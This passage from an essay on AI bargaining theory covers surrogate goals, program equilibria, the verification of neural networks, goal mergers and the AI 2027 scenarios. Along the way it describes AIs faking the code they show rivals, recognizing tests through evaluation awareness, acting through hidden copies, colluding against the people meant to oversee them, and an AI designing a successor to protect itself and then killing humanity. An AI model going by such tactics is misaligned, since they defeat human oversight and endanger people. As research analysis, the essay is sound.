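Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user, for example by offering to spend $100 on hostile advertising. In a parallel version, the person threatens to burn the $100 instead. The models were supposed to give in equally often to both threats. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than two other methods. The first trained the model on its usual answers to ordinary threats. The second split the task into steps, in which the model detected a substitute threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then answered that without seeing the original. Splitting the task also changed the model's other behavior least.

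These experiments tested whether a model can treat two threats alike, which is only half of what a surrogate goal needs. B also has to believe that A cares about the moon. And the method protects Earth only from extortion. If B wants Earth's factories, it has no reason to target a lifeless moon instead.

### Making failed talks less destructive

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. It makes disagreement less destructive without requiring the parties to agree on fair terms or on who would win a fight.

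Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work in a version of Chicken where the players can bind themselves and make payments. They replace the game with a symbolic one, play that, and carry out whatever its result prescribes:

| Result | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gives way | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

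Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the players face the same choices as before and should play the same way. But no result is worse for either player, and most are better. The extra value comes from an option that nobody would normally choose, in which one player concedes completely and gets 0 while the other gets 8. If the player who gets 8 promises to hand back 3, the two get 5 and 3. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially more common and larger.

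DiGiovanni suggests simulated war for superintelligences. They would bargain exactly as before, but if the talks failed, they would simulate the war and accept the result. This would spare people a real war, which might be fought over Earth's factories. But a safe Pareto improvement like this one guarantees only that the parties themselves end up no worse off. A winner indifferent to people could still take Earth as its prize and start mining, which people might not survive.

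The parties might also fail to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. Making failure less painful gives each party a reason to demand more, so a rival will agree only if it can see that the other's demands haven't grown. The parties may also prefer different improvements, and would then have to agree on which to choose. Early decisions, even ones that sound prudent, can rule some improvements out. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects that AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but doesn't think it is overwhelmingly likely.

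### When everyone has to sign

With many parties, one refusal can ruin Earth. Suppose that 100 indifferent AIs all have to sign, and that A would give up at most 20 million galaxies in total. A could give each of them nearly 200,000. But once 99 have signed for 1,000 each, the last can ask for almost 19.9 million, because A gets nothing without that last signature. Every AI would like to sign last, so they all wait while waste heat builds up on Earth.

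If each of the 100 AIs had an independent 1 percent chance of holding out for too much, the chance that none did would be only 37 percent. So the extra AIs that might care about Earth might also block the deal.

A could offer everyone 1,000 galaxies, provided they all accept by a set date, and bind itself never to offer more. A holdout would then lose its own 1,000 and gain nothing. This works if A commits first, but a holdout that has already bound itself to demand a million can't accept. The parties could also drop the requirement that everyone sign. If most agreed, they might be strong enough to keep the rest off Earth, as the sealing powers used their navies against ships that broke the ban.

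### Reasons to expect a deal

The best reason for optimism is how much the parties stand to gain. A values Earth at a million times what it takes to spare it, so the parties could set the terms very badly and all still come out ahead. They could even draw the amount A gives in return at random between 1,000 and 10 million. A large gain gives each side more to fight over, but an AI that risks the whole deal for better terms also has more to lose.

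Delay is another reason to settle. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two parties who take turns making offers and know everything relevant about each other should agree at once. If each round of delay shrinks the prize to a fraction d of its former size, whoever makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + d) of it and the other gets the rest. With d at 0.99, the shares are 50.3 percent and 49.7 percent. But a party that loses more from delay than its rival gets worse terms. That party would probably be A, because Earth heats up while it negotiates.

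The parties might also settle on whatever option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, and observed that people can often coordinate on one without talking. He thought armies in the Second World War could settle on using no poison gas because "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises the question of how much. "No industry on Earth" is simple in the same way. AIs trained on the same human writing would probably also find the same options obvious, which would help them settle on one.

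But two indifferent AIs might find it just as obvious to split Earth down the middle. And although Earth has a clear surface, there is no equally clear answer to how much sunlight the collectors must let through, what should happen to existing factories, or what one side should give the other in return for an agreement. Stastny and colleagues point out that equal treatment is a natural focal point for parties in symmetric positions, but A and B want different things from Earth, so they may not have such a focal point.

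### Whether bargaining or enforcement is harder

Some writers on AI cooperation think AIs could enforce a deal easily enough, by inspecting each other's code or handing everything they own to a successor they build together. These writers say nobody has worked out how AIs should choose among the deals that suit them all, and that the hardest part is telling a bargain from extortion. DiGiovanni likewise warns that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split what they are negotiating over. Skeptics reply that a clever enough AI could fake the code it shows to a rival, and that AIs that can't trust what they see have no deal to bargain about.

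Fearon's 1998 paper on treaties connects the problem of reaching an agreement with the problem of enforcing it. When states expect to deal with each other far into the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer. A treaty that bound superintelligences for billions of years would be an extreme case.

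For a deal on Earth alone, enforcement looks harder than agreeing on terms. Both sides could accept almost any terms, but an AI that broke the deal could win a sixth of everything. Agreeing on how to divide the rest of space may be much harder, because every galaxy one side gains is one the other loses. A might therefore try to reach a deal on Earth first and leave the galaxies for later. B has a reason to refuse, because A's fear for an unprotected Earth gives B an advantage in every other negotiation.

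## Agreements that depend on reading each other's source code

An AI has little reason to believe a rival's promise to spare Earth. But the rival is software, so an AI that could read its code might be able to predict whether it would spare Earth without relying on the promise.

Suppose A and B each hand in a program that decides whether to spare Earth or use it, and each program can read the other's source code before it decides. Game theorists call this a program game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither AI could do better by handing in a different one. Several people came up with the idea from 1984 on, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named it.

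Applied to Earth, Tennenholtz's own program has a single rule:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, spare Earth. Otherwise, use it.

In the payoff table for a 30-day head start, with e = 0.1, A and B both spare Earth and get 0.6 if they both submit this program. If B submits anything else, A's program uses Earth and B gets at most 0.5, so B has no reason to switch. As with any other way of binding both sides, restraint holds for any e above the tiny collective loss.

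However, even the smallest difference between the texts breaks the arrangement. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space would be enough, as would rewording the rule to use Earth if the texts differ and spare it otherwise, which means the same thing. A Python program would also use Earth if paired with its own translation into C++.

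This may matter less to A and B than it sounds, because they can talk. Oesterheld notes that parties can sometimes agree beforehand on which text to submit. But two superintelligences with different goals won't have identical code throughout. They could each install the same short program for this one decision, but each would have to show that the rest of its software followed it.

### Sparing Earth only on proof

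*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, would spare Earth if it could prove that the other program would spare Earth when facing FairBot, and would use Earth otherwise. Such proofs are possible in principle because a program follows exact rules, so a statement about what it will do can be written as a statement of arithmetic. As long as the axioms FairBot reasons from prove only true statements, FairBot never spares Earth while the other program uses it.

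When two FairBots meet, both spare Earth. This result is less obvious, because each waits for proof that the other will spare Earth, so it seems that neither will ever move first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that the two FairBots cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

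Let S be the statement that both programs will spare Earth. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of S exists. Each program then finds a proof that the other will spare Earth, so each spares it, and S is true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the two programs, so "if S is provable, then S is true" is itself provable.
2. Now write a sentence L that says: "If L is provable, then S is true." A sentence about itself looks suspicious, but logicians have known since the 1930s how to build one out of ordinary arithmetic.
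3. Suppose L is provable. A computer can check a proof line by line, so it is also provable that L is provable. Together with L, that gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
4. By step 1, if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true. But that is exactly what L says, which means we have just proved L.
5. Since L is provable, and L says that S is true in that case, we have also proved S. Both programs find this proof, and both spare Earth.

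Steps 2 to 5 are Löb's theorem, and only step 1 depends on how the programs work. The argument doesn't prove that both programs will use Earth, because such a proof would not cause a FairBot to use it.

A program that sounds friendlier does much worse. Suppose each program is trusting and spares Earth unless it can prove that the other will use it. A proof that both will use Earth now makes both use it, so the same five steps show that they will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proved this. Two AIs that each gave the other the benefit of the doubt could therefore both end up using Earth once they understood each other well enough. The same paper asked what happens when the trusting program meets the cautious one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gave a computer-checked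 proof that the cautious program uses Earth and the trusting one spares it.

FairBot has its own weakness for an AI that wants as much as it can get. It spares Earth even when the other program would do so unconditionally, so it misses a chance to take 2/3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, a variant that also requires proof that the other program would retaliate against one that always used Earth. PrudentBots spare Earth when facing each other or FairBots, but they would use it when facing an AI that cared enough about Earth to spare it whatever happened.

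### Proofs short enough to find

The programs that Barasz and colleagues analyze can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch's version stops after trying every proof of up to k characters. If k is 10, it finds nothing useful. But the length of the proof that two such programs will both spare Earth grows roughly in line with the number of digits in k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

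Critch's result also covers two different programs, even in different programming languages, as long as each spares Earth if it finds a proof, within a generous length limit, that the other will. According to Critch and colleagues, the result also holds for the clause that negotiators would probably write first: "I will spare Earth if I can prove that my doing so means you will too."

A short proof can still be hard to find. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, so trying them all is hopeless. But checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and Critch and colleagues note that if the programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A and B could therefore attach the proof to their treaty.

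The programs don't have to be perfectly predictable either. Suppose each spares Earth with probability q if it can prove that the other will do so with at least that probability. The probability that both spare it is then at least 2q − 1, which is 98 percent when q is 99 percent.

### Running the rival's program

An AI could also predict its rival by running the rival's program. If two AIs, A and B, both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem with a program that has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how it would act toward it, and does the same. When two such programs decide whether to spare Earth, one of the nested runs eventually spares it without starting another run. Each run above that one copies the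 choice, up to the two real programs.

A small ε makes the chain long, since it has 1/ε runs on average, or 100 when ε is 1 percent. A large ε makes cheating profitable. A rival that always used Earth would catch this program sparing it with probability ε, and would earn

1/2 + ε/6

on average, compared with 1/2 + e for sparing Earth. Restraint is therefore stable only if ε is no more than 6e. An AI that valued Earth at a billionth of all resources would need an ε of at most six in a billion, and chains of about 170 million runs. Proofs would suit such an AI better, if it could find them.

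With three AIs, each program simulates the other two, so every simulation starts two more unless it stops, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) fixes this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers. The list sets how many rounds to simulate, and each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so the process must end. The programs can also use the simulated rounds to tell who cheated first. Without those rounds, if A saw C using Earth, it might not be able to tell whether C was cheating or punishing B.

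The table shows what each program does, given enough time and a large enough k.

| Program | Facing itself | Facing one that always uses Earth | Facing one that always spares Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares if the texts match | Both spare | Both use | It uses, the other spares |
| FairBot | Both spare | Both use | Both spare |
| Spares unless it can prove the other will use | Both use | Both use | Both spare |
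| PrudentBot | Both spare | Both use | It uses, the other spares |
| Oesterheld's simulator | Both spare | Almost always both use | Both spare |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based programs can also cooperate with simulation-based ones, so A and B wouldn't have to use the same method.

### Many stable deals

Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilize many outcomes besides mutual restraint. The result is a folk theorem, the game-theory term for a proof that nearly any outcome can be stable if the players can punish whoever departs from it. In Tennenholtz's version, an outcome qualifies if the players can produce it by choosing independently and if it gives each of them at least its threat point, the most it can secure when all the others try to hurt it. The players all submit the same program, which prescribes the outcome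 and a punishment for anyone who submits a different one.

In the payoff table, each AI's threat point is 1/2, because it can always use Earth too. With e = 0.1, it is stable for both AIs to spare Earth or for both to use it, since neither gains by submitting a different program. A deal in which A always spares Earth and B uses it with a probability of 20 percent is also stable, and gives A 0.547 on average and B 0.613. If B could also bomb A's factories, A's threat point might fall to 0.2, and deals that left A with barely more than that would become stable too.

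Readable code can therefore make a deal between A and B enforceable, but it doesn't determine which deal they choose. Two indifferent AIs could use the same programs to enforce an agreement to split Earth in half.

### Language models that read each other's programs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test these ideas with language models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first examined whether models can predict what a program will do. The researchers asked each model whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models had more trouble predicting programs that made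 random choices.

Next, they had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. In each of ten rounds, a model could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other while playing. Some models were told to maximize their score, some to maximize it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive ones tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't substantially outperform them. The programs inspected each other's code mostly in the first round. After that, the models relied on what they had seen in earlier rounds.

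Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which type would spread in a large population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a harder game, where players collect colored coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers took over from any starting mix. So these models could read code well enough to cooperate, but they didn't reliably do so. They were much weaker than the best current models, and had probably seen many strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in training.

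Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested strategies written in ordinary prose. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum evenly or keep it all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies would do to each of the nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Two other models gave the same answer in 79 and 78 of them. The winning strategy shares with anyone who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

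When two players each say "I will share if you will," their statements are consistent with both sharing and with both refusing. The models that judged the game chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the setting rather than to either strategy. Two superintelligences would have no judge inclined to choose sharing for them. If every player always keeps the money, no player can gain by being the only one to change, as the folk theorem predicts.

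One of the nine strategies treats each rival the way that rival would treat someone who always shares. An AI that followed it would punish rivals for exploiting the defenseless, which is close to what people on Earth would need. It came third, and a strategy that refuses to share with anyone who shares unconditionally came second. In a simulated population under strong selection pressure, the protective strategy survived for about 20 percent of starting mixes. For the rest, the population settled on a mix that included the harsher strategy, and the unconditional sharers died out. But these figures depend on which nine strategies Glass included.

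Older contests between human-written programs went worse. Glass describes one from 2013 in which analyzing opponents' code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Oesterheld recalls another, from around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### The code shown and the code that runs

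In all these contests, the organizers ran exactly the program or strategy that the others had read. A and B would have no organizer, so A could show B a FairBot and run something else.

Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the outcomes single programs can then keep stable are exactly the stable outcomes of the ordinary game without code reading. With e = 0.1, the only such outcome is that both AIs use Earth.

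A fake that B might detect is a smaller problem. If A's fake gets past B with probability m, cheating earns A

1/2 + m/6

on average, so A stays honest as long as m is below 6e. This is the same limit as for ε in Oesterheld's program. If e is 0.1, B can afford to miss more than half of all fakes. If e is a billionth, B can miss no more than six in a billion.

A can give B partial evidence of which code it is running. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether two files are identical, and some chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded. But B would then have to trust the chip, which A may have built. If B supplied the chip instead, A would have to worry about what B might have hidden inside. Even a trustworthy chip can't show that A has no other computers.

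This is harder when an agreement has to last. In a program game, the programs read each other's source code and decide once. Earth has to be spared for as long as anyone might want to use it, so A could show B its real code and rewrite it the next day. Either the proof would have to cover every future version of A, or B would have to keep checking A's code.

### Predicting what a large neural network will do

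The theorems concern programs of a few lines, whereas today's AI systems are neural networks with billions or trillions of learned numbers. A can read every number in B's network and still not know what B will do. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large network. Glass calls it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, for instance that slightly changing an image won't change how the network labels it. But in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that even checking such properties is NP-complete for a common type of network, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

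AI systems have become very good at finding mathematical proofs, which should help, but someone first has to state what to prove. FairBot outputs one of two words, while a superintelligence running an economy would issue orders to millions of machines, and someone would have to define which combinations of orders count as using Earth.

One advantage of simulation, according to Cooper and colleagues, is that A can run B's network without understanding it. Simulation works in theory because the simulated program gets exactly the same input as the real one, so it can't tell that it is being simulated. But a real superintelligence gets its input from telescopes, factories and other AIs. If the simulation got any of this wrong, B's network might recognize the test and behave well only there. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that tests deter cheating only if the system can't distinguish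 them from the real situation. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some current AI systems to notice when they are being tested.

B may not have to verify the whole network. A could pass every order it sends to machines on Earth through a short program that blocks anything forbidden. B would then need a proof about that program only. This seems to me the most promising arrangement, since it brings the problem back to one the theorems cover.

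 But the network behind the short program would still be a superintelligence with a reason to look for a way around it.

### Copies, hired agents and machines

An AI could get around such an agreement by acting through someone else. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that this could make coordination harder for AIs than for people. People are easy to find and punish because they have bodies, but software that can copy itself anywhere could break an agreement and be very hard to trace.

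Filan entered a contest in which entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. Filan realized afterward that the best plan was to submit two helpers that cooperated with the third program and defected against all others. Anyone who read only the third program would have missed the scheme. Similarly, A could hand over an honest program while a copy of A, a successor, or a company A had paid dug up Siberia.

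A treaty between superintelligences A and B could require A's program to spare Earth and never to build, fund or advise anything that uses the planet. A would then have to prove that every system it might ever create, including ones more capable than itself, would also spare Earth. B would also need to know about every existing copy of A, which it can't learn from A's source code.

The program also has to control the machines. Tennenholtz assumes in his theorem that the players carry out whatever their programs choose, and notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to enforce those choices. If A's program chooses to spare Earth, that doesn't switch off a mine whose controller has failed, or one that people run for their own purposes. B would need to inspect the sites to find such mines.

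### What readable code gives away

An AI that reveals its code may also reveal how to attack it, a risk DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate with a country that has a hidden weak point. Revealing its code would also badly weaken the AI's bargaining position. If B could see from A's code that A would give up 20 million galaxies for Earth, B could demand nearly all of them.

In their remedy, which builds on Oesterheld's simulation program, each side discloses secrets only to a rival that has bound itself not to exploit them. But before A discloses anything, it has to read enough of B's code to see that B is bound, and B has the same problem with A. They might start by revealing the parts of their code that matter least for security and continue from there.

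An AI could also refuse to reveal how it works. Oesterheld notes that whoever deploys an AI system can do the same, and then none of these results apply. FairBot treats an unreadable rival like a hostile one, since it can't prove that either will spare Earth. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards programs for being easy to verify as well as for cooperating. But it also means that one secretive AI is enough to make the cautious ones use Earth.

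Human developers may have their own reasons to keep AIs from reading each other's source code. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between AIs mainly as a danger, because AIs that are supposed to check one another could collude against the people relying on them. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. Developers who limited what AIs could learn about each other to prevent collusion would also make it harder for the same AIs to agree to spare Earth.

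### Skeptics and their critics

Hanson finds it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination than people. He points out that even parties with identical values can coordinate poorly, since coordination depends on many other things. Ngo adds that an AI's goals may be somewhere in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down, and that AIs could differ from each other far more than people do, making it harder for them to predict one another. Others doubt that an AI could give an equally capable rival any convincing evidence of its intentions beyond its behavior.

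Wei Dai replies that designers, or competition among AIs, will explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution has. Some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people do, and they should tend to win because coordination is such an advantage. Dai concedes that they might not win if they had to give up too much of something else. Others add that software, unlike a human negotiator, can share exact records of what it has done and let a rival run it under controlled conditions.

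The skeptics are right about current systems, since nobody can read a large network well enough to run anything like FairBot on it. But Dai's argument is about what AIs could become, and superintelligences could presumably redesign themselves to be easier to check. Doing so during a race would be difficult. Suppose a checkable design made A's economy double every 31 days while B's doubled every 30. After a year, A would be almost 12 days behind and its share would have fallen from 50 percent to 43. If both redesigned themselves, neither would fall behind. But A would have to start before it could read B well enough to know that B was doing the same.

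## Merging goals or building a joint enforcer

If A and B rely on reading each other's code, they have to keep reading it for as long as either might want to use Earth. They could avoid this by merging their goals, with both replacing themselves with one successor that pursues a compromise between what they wanted.

### Trade or merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses from managers and employees pursuing their own interests instead of the company's. Two AIs might avoid agency costs too by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs and giving it everything they knew and owned.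 Each would have to check the new AI only once, during its construction, which Dai thought was much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

AIs that couldn't merge could rewrite their goals to match each other's. Miller and colleagues list better cooperation as one reason an AI might change its goals. But somebody has to verify the change, and Dai suggested using a trusted third party. The process might stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left to verify the change.

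A merger could also remove a protection that some people hope for. Hanson has argued that people could retire comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Any protection for people would then have to be part of the merged AI's goal.

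### What a compromise goal would do with Earth

Suppose again that A and B have 10 billion galaxies each, that sparing Earth takes 20 galaxies between them, and that A would give up as many as 20 million to spare it. Their successor scores each plan as

w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score)

where w is the weight on A's goal. A's score is the number of galaxies used for A's purposes, plus 20 million if Earth stays alive. B's score counts only the galaxies used for B's purposes.

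With w at 0.01, sparing Earth adds 200,000 to the total and giving up 20 galaxies subtracts just under 20, so the successor spares Earth. It would do the same with any w above about one in a million. Nobody has to monitor or reward it, because preserving a living Earth is one of its goals.

However, B may have its own plans for Earth. In an earlier example, B wanted to replace people with improved versions and valued this at two thousandths of all resources, or 40 million galaxies. With equal weights, the successor would replace people, and it would spare them only if w were above two thirds.

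A might also trade away Earth's protection before the merger. If B offered A 30 million extra galaxies to leave Earth out of the compromise goal, each would gain the equivalent of 10 million galaxies by its own valuation. The successor would then start with no interest in keeping Earth as it is, and A could not reverse the deal because it would no longer exist.

The wording of A's goal matters too. If the 20 million points were for living humans, the successor could keep a few thousand of them in a shelter and use the rest of the planet. A might have objected, but it would no longer exist, and its objections would have no effect unless it had written them into the goal.

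The weights are also hard to set. Scores have no natural unit, so if A multiplied all its scores by ten, it would get ten times the influence. The parties have to agree on a scale before a weight means anything. In this example, any w below a half gives B all the remaining galaxies, because each one adds more to the total if B has it. Earth aside, A would do no better with a w of 0.49 than with 0.01. The successor would divide the galaxies between A and B if each extra one mattered less to them than the one before. For instance, if their scores rose with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, A would get a fraction w of them.

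If the weights follow power, as Tomasik expects of any compromise, an AI that can do more damage will get a larger weight. That gives each AI a reason to build weapons before the talks begin.

### When a weighted average fails

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational successor. In the example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the reachable universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each.

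A successor that added up the two scores would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the other goal could foresee this and would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a successor that tossed a coin to decide which goal to pursue. But under standard decision theory, an even gamble is worth the midpoint between its two outcomes, so it can never be better than both. The AIs could therefore agree only on a successor that was irrational by this standard.

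A and B would be in the same position if A wanted Earth left as it is, B wanted it rebuilt, and neither would accept anything in exchange. A successor that tossed a coin over Earth would give people an even chance of keeping Earth as it is. In Dai's example, the country that lost the roll of the ten-sided die could go to war anyway, but A and B could not fight the result once they had handed everything over to the successor.

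Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 points, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 points to it. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stayed separate, each would try its own and expect 2.7 points. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 points from a try, and leave the safe shut. Each AI therefore expects to do better by staying separate.

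### Betting influence on being right

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a shared machine has to behave if no other policy would suit one party better without suiting the other worse. It must judge how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, which solves the problem with the safe. It must also change the weights as it learns:

new ratio of A's weight to B's = old ratio × (A's probability for the evidence / B's probability for it)

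Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30 points, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27. Under this policy, Alice and Bob in effect bet their influence over the robot on whose prediction is right. A robot with fixed weights can't follow the policy, and whatever it does instead will look worse to at least one of them.

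A could lose Earth through such a bet. Suppose A and B start with equal weights but disagree about something unrelated, such as which designs for space probes will work. Each time a test gives a result that B considered 90 percent likely and A only 10 percent, A's weight falls by a factor of nine relative to B's. After seven such results, A's weight is about 1/4,800,000 of B's, which is too small to save Earth in the example above. Beforehand, A would have put the chance of all seven results at one in 10 million, and B at nearly one in two.

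A could protect Earth by insisting on a rule that the successor must follow no matter what the evidence shows. This would waste almost nothing, since following the rule never uses more than about 20 galaxies.

Superintelligences might rarely disagree so badly. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of Critch's paper, confirms that the weights would stay fixed if the parties pooled their data and came to hold the same beliefs. But Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, and warns that they may have reasons to misstate them or to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. The theorem also leaves the starting weights open, so a machine that served one party and ignored the other would satisfy it too.

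### Goals that nobody can write down

Today's AI systems have no list of goals that a successor could average. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 discussion, a skeptic doubts that such systems could merge their goals any more easily than people could. *AI 2027 response* argues that a model's values are "fused together with its entire architecture", and that extracting them might take impractically long even with a known method. In that case, two AIs might prefer to fight, or to let chance decide which of them survives.

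Dai answers that AIs don't need explicit goals to merge. They could negotiate a compromise and build a successor that pursues it. Dai also expects AIs that keep improving themselves to end up with explicit goals, which would make them harder to manipulate and less likely to drift. In both cases, AIs with simple goals such as making paperclips would have an advantage. That is bad for Earth, because any concern for people that an AI picked up from training would probably be part of a complicated mix of goals that is hard to write down.

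*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an AI called Agent-4 that has many conflicting drives and can't tell which of them are its real goals. It puts off the question by designing a successor whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. An AI could enter a merger on similar terms, with a clause that protects the AI itself instead of specifying a goal. But the AI would then have to go on existing, so it could still break the deal.

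An AI's obligations to people could be another obstacle. Dai points out that an AI built to let people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that wasn't. This might exclude the AI most likely to represent people.

### Cheating during the handover

Each AI has to give up its resources, and each might gain by giving them up more slowly than the other. Royal families had a similar problem when they used marriages to join their interests. In 1503, James IV of Scotland married the English princess Margaret Tudor to seal a treaty of perpetual peace, but he invaded England ten years later. The couple's great-grandson inherited both kingdoms only in 1603, and until then each kingdom kept its own army.

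AIs would want to finish much sooner. In *AI 2027*, both sides design the successor and the chips that run it, then replace their old chips in stages and at about the same pace. If one side breaks the deal partway through, it has to fight the new chips in its own data centers as well as everything its rival has. Suppose that each side starts with 100 chips and that fighting strength depends on chips alone:

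| Share replaced on both sides | Chips the cheater controls | Chips against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 60% | 40 | 160 |
| 90% | 10 | 190 |

Breaking the deal becomes less attractive with every batch of chips replaced. The danger is greatest at the start, when a cheater is still as strong as it was before the deal, so *AI 2027* suggests replacing the most important chips first.

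A side that hid some industry would have trouble catching up later. If it hid 1 percent of all industry and doubled that every 30 days, it would need about 200 days to match the other 99 percent, even if the 99 percent didn't grow. The successor might well have found the hidden industry by then.

But the new chips protect the deal only if the successor AI running on them does what both sides intended. Suppose each side starts with 100 chips, and A has replaced 30 of them while B has replaced 60. If A attacks and the new chips do nothing, A has 70 old chips against B's 40. Each side therefore has to trust the successor well before the handover is complete.

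### The deals in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and rival AIs make a deal in both. In the race ending, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, both have goals their developers never intended. Their countries have built huge arsenals by 2029. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will work for everyone's good. It actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, because neither wanted to fight the other.

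The merger of goals succeeds. Consensus-1 has no rival and no need to hurry. But by early 2030 its robot economy has filled the industrial zones set aside for it and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way. In the middle of that year it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It keeps scans of their brains, along with the genomes of plants and animals, and covers Earth with data centers and laboratories. It also breeds humanlike creatures that watch and approve of its work.

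*AI 2027* adds in a note that if Earth were special to Agent-4, whose interests Agent-5 serves, Consensus-1 could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The AIs had solved their coordination problem, so Earth's fate depended only on what they wanted.

In the slowdown ending, the American AI is Safer-4, which shares the goals of the people overseeing it. DeepCent-2 contacts it in July 2028 and offers a deal. DeepCent-2 wants to do research and spread through space, and cares little about Earth or the people on it. Safer-4 and its allies are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 can also do nearly anything it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of the resources in space.

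Consensus-1 has a narrower role in this ending. The two AIs keep their own goals, and Consensus-1 enforces the treaty between them, which takes priority over any later orders. People survive, grow rich and start to settle the Solar System under a world government that the United States controls. Earth isn't a protected commons, because one side effectively owns it. Earth's safety depends on Safer-4 and the few people who direct it.

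### An offer to leave Earth alone

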